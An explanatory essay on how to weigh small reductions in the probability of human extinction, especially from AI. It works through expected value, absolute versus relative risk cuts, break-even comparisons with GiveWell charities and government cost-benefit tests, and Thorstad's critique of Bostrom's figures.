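# Weighing small changes in the probability of human extinction

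## The basic calculation and its terms

People who work to prevent human extinction often justify their work with a simple calculation. They estimate how much an action lowers the probability of extinction, multiply that by the number of lives extinction would end, and treat the product as a measure of the good the action does. The first number is usually tiny and the second enormous, so the product can be large even when the action will almost certainly change nothing. The method comes from decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. People have applied it to asteroids, nuclear war, engineered pandemics and, most often in recent years, artificial intelligence.

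In an October blog post, *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) wrote that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by AI by 0.1%, the work is surely worth doing, since "the expected number of lives saved is over eight million". Gowers had agreed to join the scientific advisory panel of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which was announced in September by Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner who had announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety.

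The arithmetic takes one line. As a fraction, 0.1% is 0.001, and the U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) puts the world's population at 8.2 billion in July 2026:

0.001 × 8,200,000,000 = 8,200,000

Other population estimates barely change the result. JIRCAS's *The Changing Global Population Landscape* (2026), from a Japanese agricultural research centre, puts the world population at about 8.3 billion, which gives a result of 8.3 million.

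Gowers's "if" introduces the 0.1% cut as a supposition, and the eight million follows from it. He did not estimate that the institute would achieve such a cut, and he wrote that he had joined the panel partly because he did not know how worried he ought to be. Nobody could have measured the institute's effect, since its first full research semester begins in January 2027, according to Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, a news report from September 2026.

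### Expected value

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In the simplest version of the extinction case, either everyone alive dies or nobody does. Suppose the probability of extinction is 10% without the institute's work and 9.9% with it. Without the work, the expected number of deaths is 0.10 × 8.2 billion, or 820 million. With it, the expected number is 0.099 × 8.2 billion, or 811.8 million, which is 8.2 million fewer.

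Starting from a higher probability changes both numbers and leaves the difference alone. If the work takes the probability from 50% to 49.9%, expected deaths fall from 4,100 million to 4,091.8 million, which is again a fall of 8.2 million. Write p₀ for the probability of extinction without the action, p₁ for the probability with it, and N for the number of lives at stake. Then

p₀N − p₁N = (p₀ − p₁)N = δN

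where δ, the risk difference, is the probability without the action minus the probability with it. Someone who already knows δ does not need to know how likely extinction is overall.

The expected number of lives saved is an average over possible outcomes. Nobody who accepts the calculation thinks that some eight million identifiable people will be saved, because AI will either kill everyone or it will not. Across a thousand copies of the present situation, a risk difference of 0.001 means that the work, if it never does harm, prevents extinction in one copy and makes no difference in the other 999. Saving 8.2 billion people in that one copy averages 8.2 million per copy.

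Choosing between options on the basis of this number requires a decision rule. The orthodox rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states it, is to prefer the option with the greatest expected value. Under this rule, a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving everyone is as good as saving 8.2 million people for certain, and better than saving eight million for certain.

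Decision theorists usually measure outcomes in utility, a scale of how desirable each outcome is to the person choosing. Counting lives instead requires an assumption about what is valuable. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom explicitly assumed that lives usually have significant positive value and that this value adds up, so that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. He offered this as a simplification that one could relax. The calculation relies on it to treat 8.2 billion deaths as exactly a thousand times as bad as 8.2 million.

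### Credence

The probabilities in the example are credences, a person's degrees of belief in a claim, rather than frequencies. An insurer can count how many houses burn down each year, but humanity has never gone extinct, and there is no set of similar planets to count. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, someone who is 80% confident that a possibility holds has a credence of 0.8 in it.

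Betting is one way to give such numbers meaning. A person whose credence in rain tomorrow is 0.8 should find $80 an acceptable price for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains. Betting also shows why a person's credences must be consistent. Someone with a credence of 0.75 that a claim is true and 0.30 that it is false would pay $75 for a ticket on the first and $30 for a ticket on the second, or $105 for two tickets of which exactly one will pay $100. To avoid this sure loss, the two credences must sum to 1, so anyone who puts extinction at 10% must put survival at 90%. This requirement still allows a credence of 1% in extinction and 99% in survival, or 50% in each, and philosophers disagree about how much more reason requires.

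Some people assign a high probability to extinction by AI. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Gowers said that a 30% chance within five years is not an extreme view in some circles. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported odds of 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher among AI researchers. By the autumn of 2026, there was intense public argument over such forecasts.

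Bostrom defines the probability of a catastrophe as roughly the credence that an ideally reasonable observer would give it on the evidence now available, which may differ from what any particular person believes. In his example, an empty cave is unsafe for you if you cannot tell whether a hungry lion is inside. Extinction risk in this sense can be 10% even if humanity will never go extinct. It can also change because somebody learns something, even if nothing else has changed.

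### Extinction and existential risk

Extinction risk is the probability that humanity dies out within a stated period. People often omit the period, even though a 10% risk over five years is very different from a 10% risk over a century.

Existential risk is a wider class than extinction risk. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that could bring intelligent life from Earth to an early end, or permanently wipe out most of its potential to develop in a good way. He divides the class into four types, the first of which is human extinction. The second is permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, meaning roughly the maximum feasible control over nature. The third is flawed realisation, in which humanity reaches maturity in a way that is dismal and irreparable. The fourth is subsequent ruination, in which humanity reaches maturity with good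 prospects but later loses them permanently. A disaster that kills most people, but from which the survivors fully recover, belongs to none of the four.

The word "risk" can mean either the chance of an event or the event itself. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, keeps the two apart by treating an existential risk as a risk of an existential catastrophe. Everyday usage is looser. Gowers tells his readers that he uses "x-risk", short for existential risk, to mean extinction by AI alone, and "the probability of x-risk" to mean the probability of that extinction.

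Multiplying a reduction in risk by 8.2 billion gives the expected number of present lives saved only if the event would kill everybody. A stagnant or badly flawed future might kill none of the people now alive, so taking 0.1 percentage points off the probability of permanent stagnation might not save any of them, however bad stagnation would be on other grounds. Bostrom reported that estimates of 10% to 20% for this century were fairly typical among people who had studied the matter, but those estimates were for total existential risk, which includes such futures. The share that consists of extinction could be a good deal smaller, and only that share belongs in a calculation of present lives saved. A forecast of "AI catastrophe" may also include outcomes other than extinction, so its definition needs checking before anyone multiplies it by the world's population.

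### Absolute and relative reductions

"Reduce the probability by 0.1%" can mean an absolute or a relative reduction. An absolute reduction subtracts 0.1 percentage points, so 10% becomes 9.9%. A relative reduction removes a thousandth of the existing risk, so 10% becomes 9.99%. In the relative case, the risk difference is 0.01 percentage points, or 0.0001, and the expected number of lives saved is 820,000 instead of 8.2 million.

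The absolute reading gives 8.2 million whatever the starting point. On the relative reading the answer depends heavily on how likely extinction was to begin with:

| Probability of extinction without the action | Risk difference after a 0.1% relative cut | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.001 percentage points | 82,000 |
| 10% | 0.01 percentage points | 820,000 |
| 30% | 0.03 percentage points | 2.46 million |
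| 50% | 0.05 percentage points | 4.1 million |

The absolute and relative readings agree only if extinction is otherwise certain. Gowers's total of over eight million therefore fits the absolute reading. Bostrom avoids the ambiguity by stating reductions in percentage points, such as "one millionth of one percentage point". That is a risk difference of one in a hundred million, or 82 expected lives at today's population.

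Both forms are valid, and each suits a different kind of knowledge. Someone who thinks that a safety technique would prevent one in a thousand of the accidents that lead to extinction has a relative estimate, and must multiply it by the baseline risk before comparing it with anything else. Two people who agree about the technique can then differ fiftyfold about its value if one puts the probability of extinction at 1% and the other at 50%.

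### What goes into the comparison

Even if the product δN is large, another action may do more good. The comparison has four inputs. Gowers's sentence includes the risk difference (δ) and the stake (N), which is the number of lives, or the amount of value, that extinction would destroy. The other two are the cost of the action and the best alternative use of the same resources. If that alternative would save B lives in expectation, the action does more good when δN, with N counted in lives, is greater than B.

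The cost term includes time as well as money. A mathematical institute mainly uses the working time of mathematicians, who could instead prove theorems or campaign. Gowers reports that Tsimerman readily admits that an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more for safety than better mathematical theory, especially in the short term. Tsimerman's answer is that the problem needs everyone to help. In terms of the four inputs, he is comparing what mathematicians can add by doing mathematics with what they could add to the effort for a treaty, which may be small even if a treaty would be very valuable.

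Each input may be uncertain. The world's population is the most certain, though the number of lives at stake is much harder to estimate if it includes people not yet born. Costs can exceed estimates. The good that an alternative would do is sometimes well known, because researchers can test a vaccine or a bed net by giving it to some people and not to others and comparing how many die in each group.

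The risk difference can't be tested this way because nobody ever observes it. There is only one humanity, and it will either have the institute or not. If people are still alive in 2100, their survival will fit equally well with the institute having cut the risk from 10% to 9.9% or having had no effect, and if humanity is extinct, no one will be left to check. The risk difference is one credence minus another, and at least one of them concerns a world that never comes about. Bostrom wrote that most existential risk over the next century may lie in speculative scenarios to which no rigorous statistical method can assign precise probabilities, but that a risk can be hard to quantify without being negligible.

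When δ is uncertain, the calculation can use its expected value, which is the average of its possible values weighted by their probabilities. Suppose someone thinks it 90% likely that the institute will achieve nothing and 10% likely that it will lower the probability of extinction by one percentage point. The expected value is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, the same as Gowers's figure. So the same 0.1% can stand for a small effect that is nearly certain or a larger one that probably will not happen. Possible harm enters the average as a negative number.

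### Why extinction gets this treatment

Much of the reason goes back to a thought experiment in *Reasons and Persons*, where the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Each is worse than the one before. Parfit wrote that most people believe the greater difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%. They are right if only deaths count. With today's population, that war would kill about 8.1 billion people, and a war that killed everyone would kill 82 million more.

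Parfit thought the second difference, between killing 99% of people and killing everyone, "very much greater". The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If the survivors of the lesser war rebuild, nearly all of civilised history is still to come, and killing the last 1% would prevent all of it. He expected two groups to agree. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of happiness, would mourn the lost future happiness. People who see little value in a mere sum of happiness, but care about science, the arts and progress towards a just world, would mourn the lost achievements, the highest of which would probably have come in later centuries.

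*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) argues that each year of delay in settling the reachable universe prevents a very large number of happy lives, but that a standard utilitarian should still put the safety of technological development ahead of its speed, to maximise the probability that the settling happens at all. By 2013 Bostrom had turned this into a rule of thumb he called maxipok: maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe. His most cautious estimate of the lives at stake was at least 10¹⁶, more than a million times the number of people alive today. With so many lives at stake, a very small risk difference can outweigh almost anything else, which is how small changes in the probability of extinction became so important in arguments about what to do. Gowers's example does not depend on future lives, because he counted only people who are alive now.

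The calculation leaves open several questions that affect how far it can guide a choice. One is whether a small reduction in extinction risk beats the best alternative if only people now alive count, and how much later generations add. Another is how to estimate the risk difference, which nobody can observe. Any estimate rests on an argument that may contain a mistake and on forecasts that may be poor, and an unusually high estimate may reflect noise more than the merits of the action. Someone who takes these problems seriously may conclude that the evidence supports no single probability, and will still have to decide. Even someone sure of every number can ask whether expected value is the right guide when the chance of making any difference is one in a thousand, or one in a hundred million.

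## The comparison when only people now alive are counted

Let C be the cost of an action that lowers extinction risk and c the cost of saving one life elsewhere, so that the same money would save C/c lives. The action does exactly as much good as that alternative when δN = C/c, which gives the break-even reduction:

δ* = C / (cN)

If the action lowers the probability of extinction by more than δ*, it saves more lives in expectation than the alternative would. When N is the number of people alive today, the comparison doesn't depend on how much future generations are worth. It doesn't require putting a price on a life either, because both options are measured in lives saved.

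Suppose the action costs $1 billion and a charity can save a life for $5,000. The money would save 200,000 lives elsewhere, and 200,000 divided by 8.2 billion is about 0.000024. The break-even reduction is therefore about 0.0024 percentage points, or one in 41,000. It rises in proportion to the cost:

| Cost of the action | Lives the money would save elsewhere | Break-even reduction |
|---|---|---|
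| $10 million | 2,000 | one in 4.1 million |
| $1 billion | 200,000 | one in 41,000 |
| $41 billion | 8.2 million | one in 1,000 |
| $400 billion | 80 million | about one in 100 |

Gowers supposed a cut of 0.1 percentage points, or one in 1,000. A mathematical institute that achieved it could spend up to $41 billion and still do as well as the charity.

### What it costs to save a life elsewhere

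The $5,000 figure is close to current estimates. GiveWell (2021), an American charity evaluator, estimates that saving a life costs $3,500 with vitamin A supplements, $4,000 with malaria medicine, $4,500 with incentives to vaccinate infants and $5,500 with malaria nets. It last updated these figures in November 2025. Between 2009 and 2024 it directed more than $1.45 billion to the charities that run these programmes, and it estimates that the money will save about 340,000 lives, or one for every $4,300. At $3,500 a life, a $1 billion action breaks even if it reduces the probability of extinction by one in 29,000, and at $5,500 a life, by one in 45,000.

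Those are averages over past grants, and an extra billion dollars would probably save fewer lives per dollar. In a GiveWell example, a charity spends its first $1 million on bed nets where malaria is worst and saves a life for every $5,000. The next $2 million goes to places with less malaria, where saving a life costs $8,000. At that price, the break-even reduction falls to one in 66,000. This matters more for actions that need more money, because nobody could spend $400 billion on bed nets at today's price per life.

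Counting years of life instead of lives, by contrast, raises the break-even reduction. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (Lewis 2018), a rough estimate that counts only existing people, takes the average person to be 38 and to have 32.5 years left. A small child saved by a malaria programme might live another 65 years, twice as many, so the break-even reduction doubles to about one in 20,000.

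The value of reducing extinction risk also depends on when the risk occurs. Lewis assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century, spread evenly, so half of it falls more than fifty years from now, when many of the people now alive will have died of other causes. An action that cuts the risk in the next ten years protects nearly all of the 8.2 billion people now alive. When only they are counted, it is worth much more than the same cut in the risk for the 2090s, which would protect few of them.

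### Which side of the line

Nobody can measure δ, but the comparison requires only a judgement of whether δ is above or below δ*, which a person may be able to make with little idea of the exact figure. Someone who can't tell whether a $1 billion programme would cut the risk by one in 500 or one in 5,000 can still be confident that it would cut it by more than one in 41,000. GiveWell (2023) calls its own estimates "extremely rough" and uses them in much the same way, mainly to decide whether a programme clears a bar. Since May 2026 that bar has been six times the good done by using cash to raise the consumption of very poor people.

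The comparison gives a clear answer when the whole plausible range of δ lies on one side of the line, but often the range includes values on both sides. Suppose that, for all someone knows, the $1 billion programme might cut the risk by one in a thousand, which is far above the line, or by one in a million, which is far below it. If they use the expected value of δ, the larger reduction dominates, and a credence of about 2.4% in it is enough on its own to reach the line. The disagreement is then about whether one in a thousand deserves a credence of 2% or 5%, which is hard to answer with any confidence.

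The most that a reduction in risk can cost and still be worthwhile also depends heavily on what it is compared with. In the online discussion *Prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people*, one contributor estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would save lives more cheaply than GiveWell's top charities if it cost less than $234 billion. The same cut would pass a US government cost-benefit test if it cost less than $16.5 trillion, 70 times as much. At $5,000 per life and a population of 8.2 billion, the first figure rises to $410 billion. Both thresholds are too high to the extent that existential risk includes futures in which nobody dies early, but the gap between them comes mostly from the different values of a life used in the two tests.

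### The value of a statistical life

Many governments use a figure called the value of a statistical life to decide how much to spend on safer roads or cleaner air. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,420 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average. The value of a statistical life is then $14.2 million, which is the US Department of Transportation's figure for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. Economists estimate it by asking people what they would pay, or by looking at what they spend on bicycle helmets and smoke alarms and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs.

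Some people object to any such figure because they think a life has no price. The usual reply is that the figure measures what people will pay for a small reduction in risk, and that nobody would accept $14.2 million in exchange for certain death. People already make these trades. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) notes that safety plays a significant part in people's choices of jobs and consumer products. Governments also imply a figure each time they decide whether to build a crash barrier, even if they refuse to name one.

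I find no such easy reply to a related worry, which is that the figure depends on what people can afford.

Americans pay more for safety than people in poor countries do because they have more money, so a comparison based on the value of a statistical life favours the rich. That value is disputed even within one country. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed in 2023 to double it for children, and the economist W. Kip Viscusi told the agency there was "no sound rationale" for its approach, according to a February 2026 notice in the Federal Register.

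### What governments should pay

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply this standard test to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They consider events that kill at least five billion people, whether or not anyone survives. This threshold is sensible when only present people are counted, because such an event is more than half as bad as extinction.

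Shulman and Thornley rely mainly on the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risk over the next hundred years, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17%. Spread evenly, that is 1.85% per decade. World population will stay below nine billion until 2035, so an American's chance of dying in a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people is at least five in nine. The average citizen's risk over the decade is therefore about 1%, which they note is about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. One weakness is that Ord's AI figure is for existential catastrophe, which includes an AI takeover that left people alive but powerless.

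They then list measures that the US government could fund: vaccines and protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. Their itemised costs come to about $320 billion over ten years, which they round up to $400 billion. They expect the whole package to cut the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to Americans follows in four steps:

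- A cut of 0.1 points lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
- Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
- At $7 million a life, the lowest value in the Department of Transportation's range at the time, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting at 7% a year for ten years, as if every benefit arrived at the end of the decade, leaves $646 billion.

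The benefit exceeds the cost even when only Americans now alive are counted, since they would receive about 80% of the life-years saved, worth $517 billion. The margin is not large. On these cautious inputs the break-even reduction is about 0.06 percentage points, so the package would fail if it did half as much good as the paper's minimum estimate. The paper's best guess is a reduction of 0.5 points. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is about $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost, and the break-even reduction falls to 0.025 points, or one in 4,000.

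The comparison therefore depends heavily on the 0.1-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend this figure by asking readers to imagine a large set of worlds that match the available evidence, and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, but how low it is depends on the starting risk, even though that risk drops out of the formula. A cut of 0.1 points removes about a twentieth of a 1.85% risk, but someone who put the risk for the decade at 0.1% would have to believe that the package eliminated it.

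One argument for preventing pandemics doesn't depend on unprecedented events. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Cutting the annual chance of one from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the proposed pandemic measures cost.

A donor who cares equally about people everywhere would judge the package differently. A cut of 0.1 points saves five million lives worldwide in expectation, at $80,000 each, which is 16 times the cost of saving a life through malaria nets and similar programmes. Even with a cut of 0.5 points, each life costs $16,000. Some measures in the package will cost much less per life than the average, and those are the ones such a donor should consider.

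### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

Shulman and Thornley test one package at one price, while *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) calculates the best amount to spend. Jones, a Stanford economist, starts from the value of a statistical life. At $10 million per life, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, more than a year's GDP per person.

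In the model, a representative person divides their income between consumption and reducing a one-time extinction risk. They should keep spending until the last dollar does as much good by lowering the risk as it would have done in consumption. If s is the share of income that goes on reducing the risk, the best choice satisfies

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and the value of remaining life is measured in years of present consumption. Jones starts with values he regards as lower bounds: 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for the risk and 180 for the value of life. Their product is 1.8%, so spending at least that share of GDP could be best.

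In the full model, which leaves out future generations, the effectiveness of spending depends on how much people have already spent. In the baseline case, the risk is 1% over ten years, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The best share falls to 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk.

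Because the true inputs are unknown, Jones ran the model ten million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges, including a risk from 0% to 2%. The best share of GDP to spend each year on reducing the risk averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. The best share is zero when the risk is small and spending does little to reduce it. In the baseline case, it falls to zero if the assumed risk is 0.1% instead of 1%.

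The 8.1% average is easy to read too much into because it depends on ranges that Jones chose. The range for effectiveness has no data behind it, since no one has ever tried spending a year's GDP on AI safety. The one-third of runs with no spending also matters as much as the average. Still, the case for spending at least something holds across a wide range of inputs and fails only under a fairly specific combination of low risk and ineffective spending.

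### When the benefit comes with added risk

The same arithmetic gives the added extinction risk that an action's benefits can justify. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) considers an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a small one-time chance of killing everyone. Under one common assumption about how people value extra income, they should accept a 33% risk. If extra income loses its value faster as people get richer, the acceptable risk drops to 2% or less, because the added consumption is worth little compared with staying alive. It rises to about 25% if the AI also halves the ordinary death rate, because a person who cares only about staying alive should consider the total risk of death, whether from cancer or AI.

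Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, asks whether speeding up science is good if new discoveries also help people engineer pandemics. Clancy, then a research fellow at the funder Open Philanthropy, compares the world as it is with one that pauses science for a year. The pause leaves people somewhat poorer and less healthy, but what he calls the time of perils starts a year later.

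In a simplified version of the break-even calculation, a person is born just as the perils begin and later has a child. A year of science exposes the person to an added chance d of dying, and if they die the child is never born, so the expected loss is 2d lifetimes. The benefits arrive late and go only to the child, whose lifetime welfare rises by about 0.125% through income and 0.261% through health. The loss equals the gain when d is about 0.2%. In Clancy's fuller models, the break-even is an added death rate of between 0.13% and 0.15% a year.

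To estimate the actual figure, he used a forecasting tournament of specialists and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The superforecasters' answers imply an added death rate of 0.0021% a year, and the biosecurity experts' answers imply 0.0385%. Both are well below the break-even rate, so if only deaths matter, faster science is better whichever group is right.

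Extinction changes this, because it would also destroy whatever future lies beyond the period that Clancy's model can forecast. He calculates how valuable that future would have to be, in years of the present world population's welfare, for a pause in science to be worthwhile. The superforecasters' answers imply an annual extinction risk of 0.00016% (one in 625,000) once the perils begin, and the experts' answers imply 0.02286% (one in 4,375), about 140 times as high. With the experts' risk, the break-even value is between 95 and 472 years, depending on how the model treats health. With the superforecasters' risk, it is between about 19,000 and 91,000 years. Someone who values that future at 1,000 years should therefore pause science if the experts are right and speed it up if the superforecasters are.

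Clancy gives the superforecasters' view a credence of about three in four. He also thinks it may be too late for a pause to help, or that faster science may shorten the dangerous period, and he estimates a chance of about 6% that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk. He admits that this doesn't settle the question, since a large enough loss in that 6% of cases could outweigh the gains in the other cases. He doesn't calculate whether it would, because he distrusts models that extrapolate so far from experience. He recommends pursuing faster science and lower risk as separate goals.

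### One person's risk and everyone's

Jones takes a value that comes from small, individual risks and applies it to a risk that everybody shares, as do Shulman and Thornley. But a worker who takes a dangerous job for higher pay expects their family to outlive them and perhaps to benefit from the money. In an extinction the family dies too, and many parents would pay far more to prevent that than to protect themselves alone. Shulman and Thornley add that death by famine or plague is worse than death in a car crash, and that British and American authorities have recommended a higher value for cancer deaths on similar grounds. This suggests that the standard figure is too low for extinction.

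The size of the risk lowers the amount worth spending. People's choices show what they will pay to avoid a risk of about one in 10,000, but they can't pay a hundred times as much to avoid a risk of one in 100, because they would run out of money. Jones's model allows for this by treating each dollar of lost consumption as a greater loss than the one before. In the baseline case, the full solution gives a best share of 15.8% of GDP, while a simple approximation that ignores this effect gives 40%. The effect matters less for Shulman and Thornley's package, which lowers each American's risk by about one in 1,800 over ten years and costs about $1,200 a person.

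A road-safety programme that saves 181,500 lives in expectation will save roughly that many, but a catastrophe programme with the same expected benefit will, in 999 cases out of 1,000, prevent no catastrophe. A cost-benefit test treats the programmes alike because both reduce each citizen's chance of dying by the same amount, but some people think that a government should prefer the one that will almost certainly work. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious inputs, such a person would reject the package only if they valued protection from a shared catastrophe less than about 62% as much as equal protection from ordinary accidents. On the inputs Shulman and Thornley prefer, the threshold is 5%.

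## What future generations add to the value of a small reduction

Counting only people now alive caps the stake at 8.2 billion lives. If people not yet born count too, the stake grows and the break-even reduction shrinks in proportion. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom supposed that a billion people live on Earth at any one time, for another billion years, and that each lives for a hundred years. That makes

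1,000,000,000 × 1,000,000,000 ÷ 100 = 10¹⁶ lives

Reducing the probability of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) is then worth 100 million lives in expectation, compared with 82 when only present people count. At $5,000 per life, a $1 billion action would break even if it reduced the probability by one in 50 billion, instead of one in 41,000.

Bostrom called these assumptions conservative because they leave out space settlement and minds that run on computers. Including both, he estimated 10⁵² lives. With that many lives at stake, almost any reduction in extinction risk is worth more than every ordinary use of money.

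### A risk that returns every century

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks such figures are far too high. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), he argues that Bostrom's calculation and others like it use cumulative risk where they should use period risk, ignore background risk, and neglect how populations change. The others include an estimate by Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill that early asteroid detection cost 14 cents per life saved. Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that more good lives make a better world, so his objections apply even if one shares Bostrom's values.

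Period risk is the probability of extinction in one period, such as a century. Cumulative risk is the probability that it happens at least once over many periods. If the period risk is r in each of n centuries, the cumulative risk is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

With a risk of 1% per century, the cumulative risk is 63% over a hundred centuries and more than 99.99% over a thousand.

Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives require humanity to survive for ten million centuries, so his reduction of 10⁻⁸ is a cut in cumulative risk over that whole period. For humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long at a constant risk, the risk must be below about two in a million per century. Ord puts existential risk in this century at one in six, roughly 90,000 times higher. Thorstad concludes that Bostrom's "small" reduction is enormous, and that people alive today could not make it because most of the risk lies in centuries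 they do not control. He calculates that a generation running a one-in-ten risk takes on as much risk as a hundred thousand generations would if each kept to a limit of one in a million.

That conclusion holds only if humanity would otherwise have almost no chance of lasting a billion years. If humanity would have a 10% chance of lasting that long once it got through this century, cutting this century's risk by one in ten million would cut the cumulative risk by one in a hundred million, which is Bostrom's figure. His arithmetic is correct, but how relevant it is to anything people can do now depends on how dangerous later centuries will be.

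### What a cut in this century's risk is worth

Thorstad works this out in *High risk, low reward*, using a model that he takes from Ord. Each century that humanity survives has the same value v, the risk r is the same in every century, and extinction ends all value. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If humanity gets through this century, it gains this century's v and still has the whole series ahead of it, which makes v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r. An action that lowers this century's risk by δ raises the chance of getting through by δ, so it adds

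δv/r

A relative cut removes a share f of the existing risk r, so δ = fr. The value the action adds, δv/r, is then only fv, whatever the initial risk.

If the extinction risk is 20% per century, surviving this century is worth five centuries of human life, so cutting this century's risk by 0.1 percentage points adds 0.005v, where v is the value of one century. If the risk is 1% per century, surviving is worth a hundred centuries, and the same cut adds 0.1v. With ten billion lives per century, the cut is worth 50 million lives at 20% risk and a billion at 1%, compared with 8.2 million if only people alive today count. Counting years of life instead of lives widens these gaps about threefold, because most people alive today have already lived part of their lives.

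A 1% relative cut in the risk is worth 0.01v, or 100 million lives, whether the risk is 20% or 1%. At 20%, the cut removes 0.2 percentage points but protects a future that will probably be short. At 1%, it removes only 0.01 points, but the expected future is twenty times as long. People who want to persuade others to work on extinction risk often argue that the risk is very high. In this model, a risk that stays high does not make a relative cut more valuable, and it makes a fixed absolute cut less valuable.

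In Bostrom's example, with a population of a billion people, a 10⁻⁸ cut in this century's extinction risk is worth a hundred million lives. If the risk is instead a constant 20% per century, the same cut is worth about 50 lives, or about 1,000 at 1% per century.

Two changes to the model raise these values, but not to anything close to Bostrom's. First, the value of each century might grow, because later centuries may hold more people or happier ones. At 20% risk per century, a 10% relative cut in this century's risk is worth 0.5v instead of 0.1v if the value grows by v every century, and 4.5v if it grows with the square of time. Growth adds much more when the risk is already low. At 0.2% per century, the same cut is worth 50v with linear growth and about 50,000v with quadratic growth. Second, the action might lower the risk in every future century, not just this one. At 20% risk, a permanent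 10% relative cut is worth about 0.56v, and even a permanent 90% cut is worth only 45v.

### A dangerous period that ends

The most important assumption is that the risk never changes. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* replaces it with risks that vary over time. The variation that matters most in this debate is the "time of perils" hypothesis, often attributed to the astronomer Carl Sagan. It holds that extinction risk is high now because humanity acquired dangerous technology before learning to manage it, but that the risk will fall to a permanently low level if humanity survives the next few centuries.

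Suppose the risk is r for k centuries, counting this one, and q in every century after that. Getting through this century is then worth

v[1 − (1 − r)ᵏ]/r + (1 − r)ᵏ⁻¹ × v(1 − q)/q

The first term is the value of the dangerous centuries, and the second is the value of the safe future multiplied by the chance of reaching it. With a risk of 20% for two centuries and 0.1% afterwards, the terms are 1.8v and 0.8 × 999v, which add up to about 801v. The table gives the value of reducing this century's risk under four assumptions, and the break-even reduction for a $1 billion action if each century has ten billion lives.

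| Risk per century | Value of getting through this century | 0.1-point cut | 1% relative cut | Break-even reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% for ever | 5v | 0.005v | 0.01v | one in 250,000 |
| 1% for ever | 100v | 0.1v | 0.01v | one in 5 million |
| 20% for ten centuries, then 0.1% | 139v | 0.14v | 0.28v | one in 7 million |
| 20% for two centuries, then 0.1% | 801v | 0.8v | 1.6v | one in 40 million |

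A short time of perils makes reducing extinction risk today 160 times as valuable as it would be if the risk stayed at 20%. The length of the dangerous period matters as much as the safety that follows it. Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20% daily chance of dying for one weekend with someone who faces it every day for a year. The first person has good reason to buy safety measures. The second will almost certainly die before the year ends and would do better to enjoy the time they have.

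Thorstad doubts that the dangerous period will be both short and followed by great safety. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad thinks that neither explains how wisdom would cut the risk by a factor of thousands. Uniting countries into one decision-maker, for example, would increase their concern about the risk by a factor of twenty at most, since several countries each hold at least 5% of the world's population. In a 2020 economic model, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that as people grow richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments for a short dangerous period followed by safety. He objects that consumption drives the risk in the model, whereas engineered pandemics and AI come from technology, and that the result assumes societies spend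 the right amount on safety, which they have not done so far.

Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but removing all natural risks would hardly change the total risk. Ord estimates natural risks at one in 10,000 for the coming century and the total at one in six.

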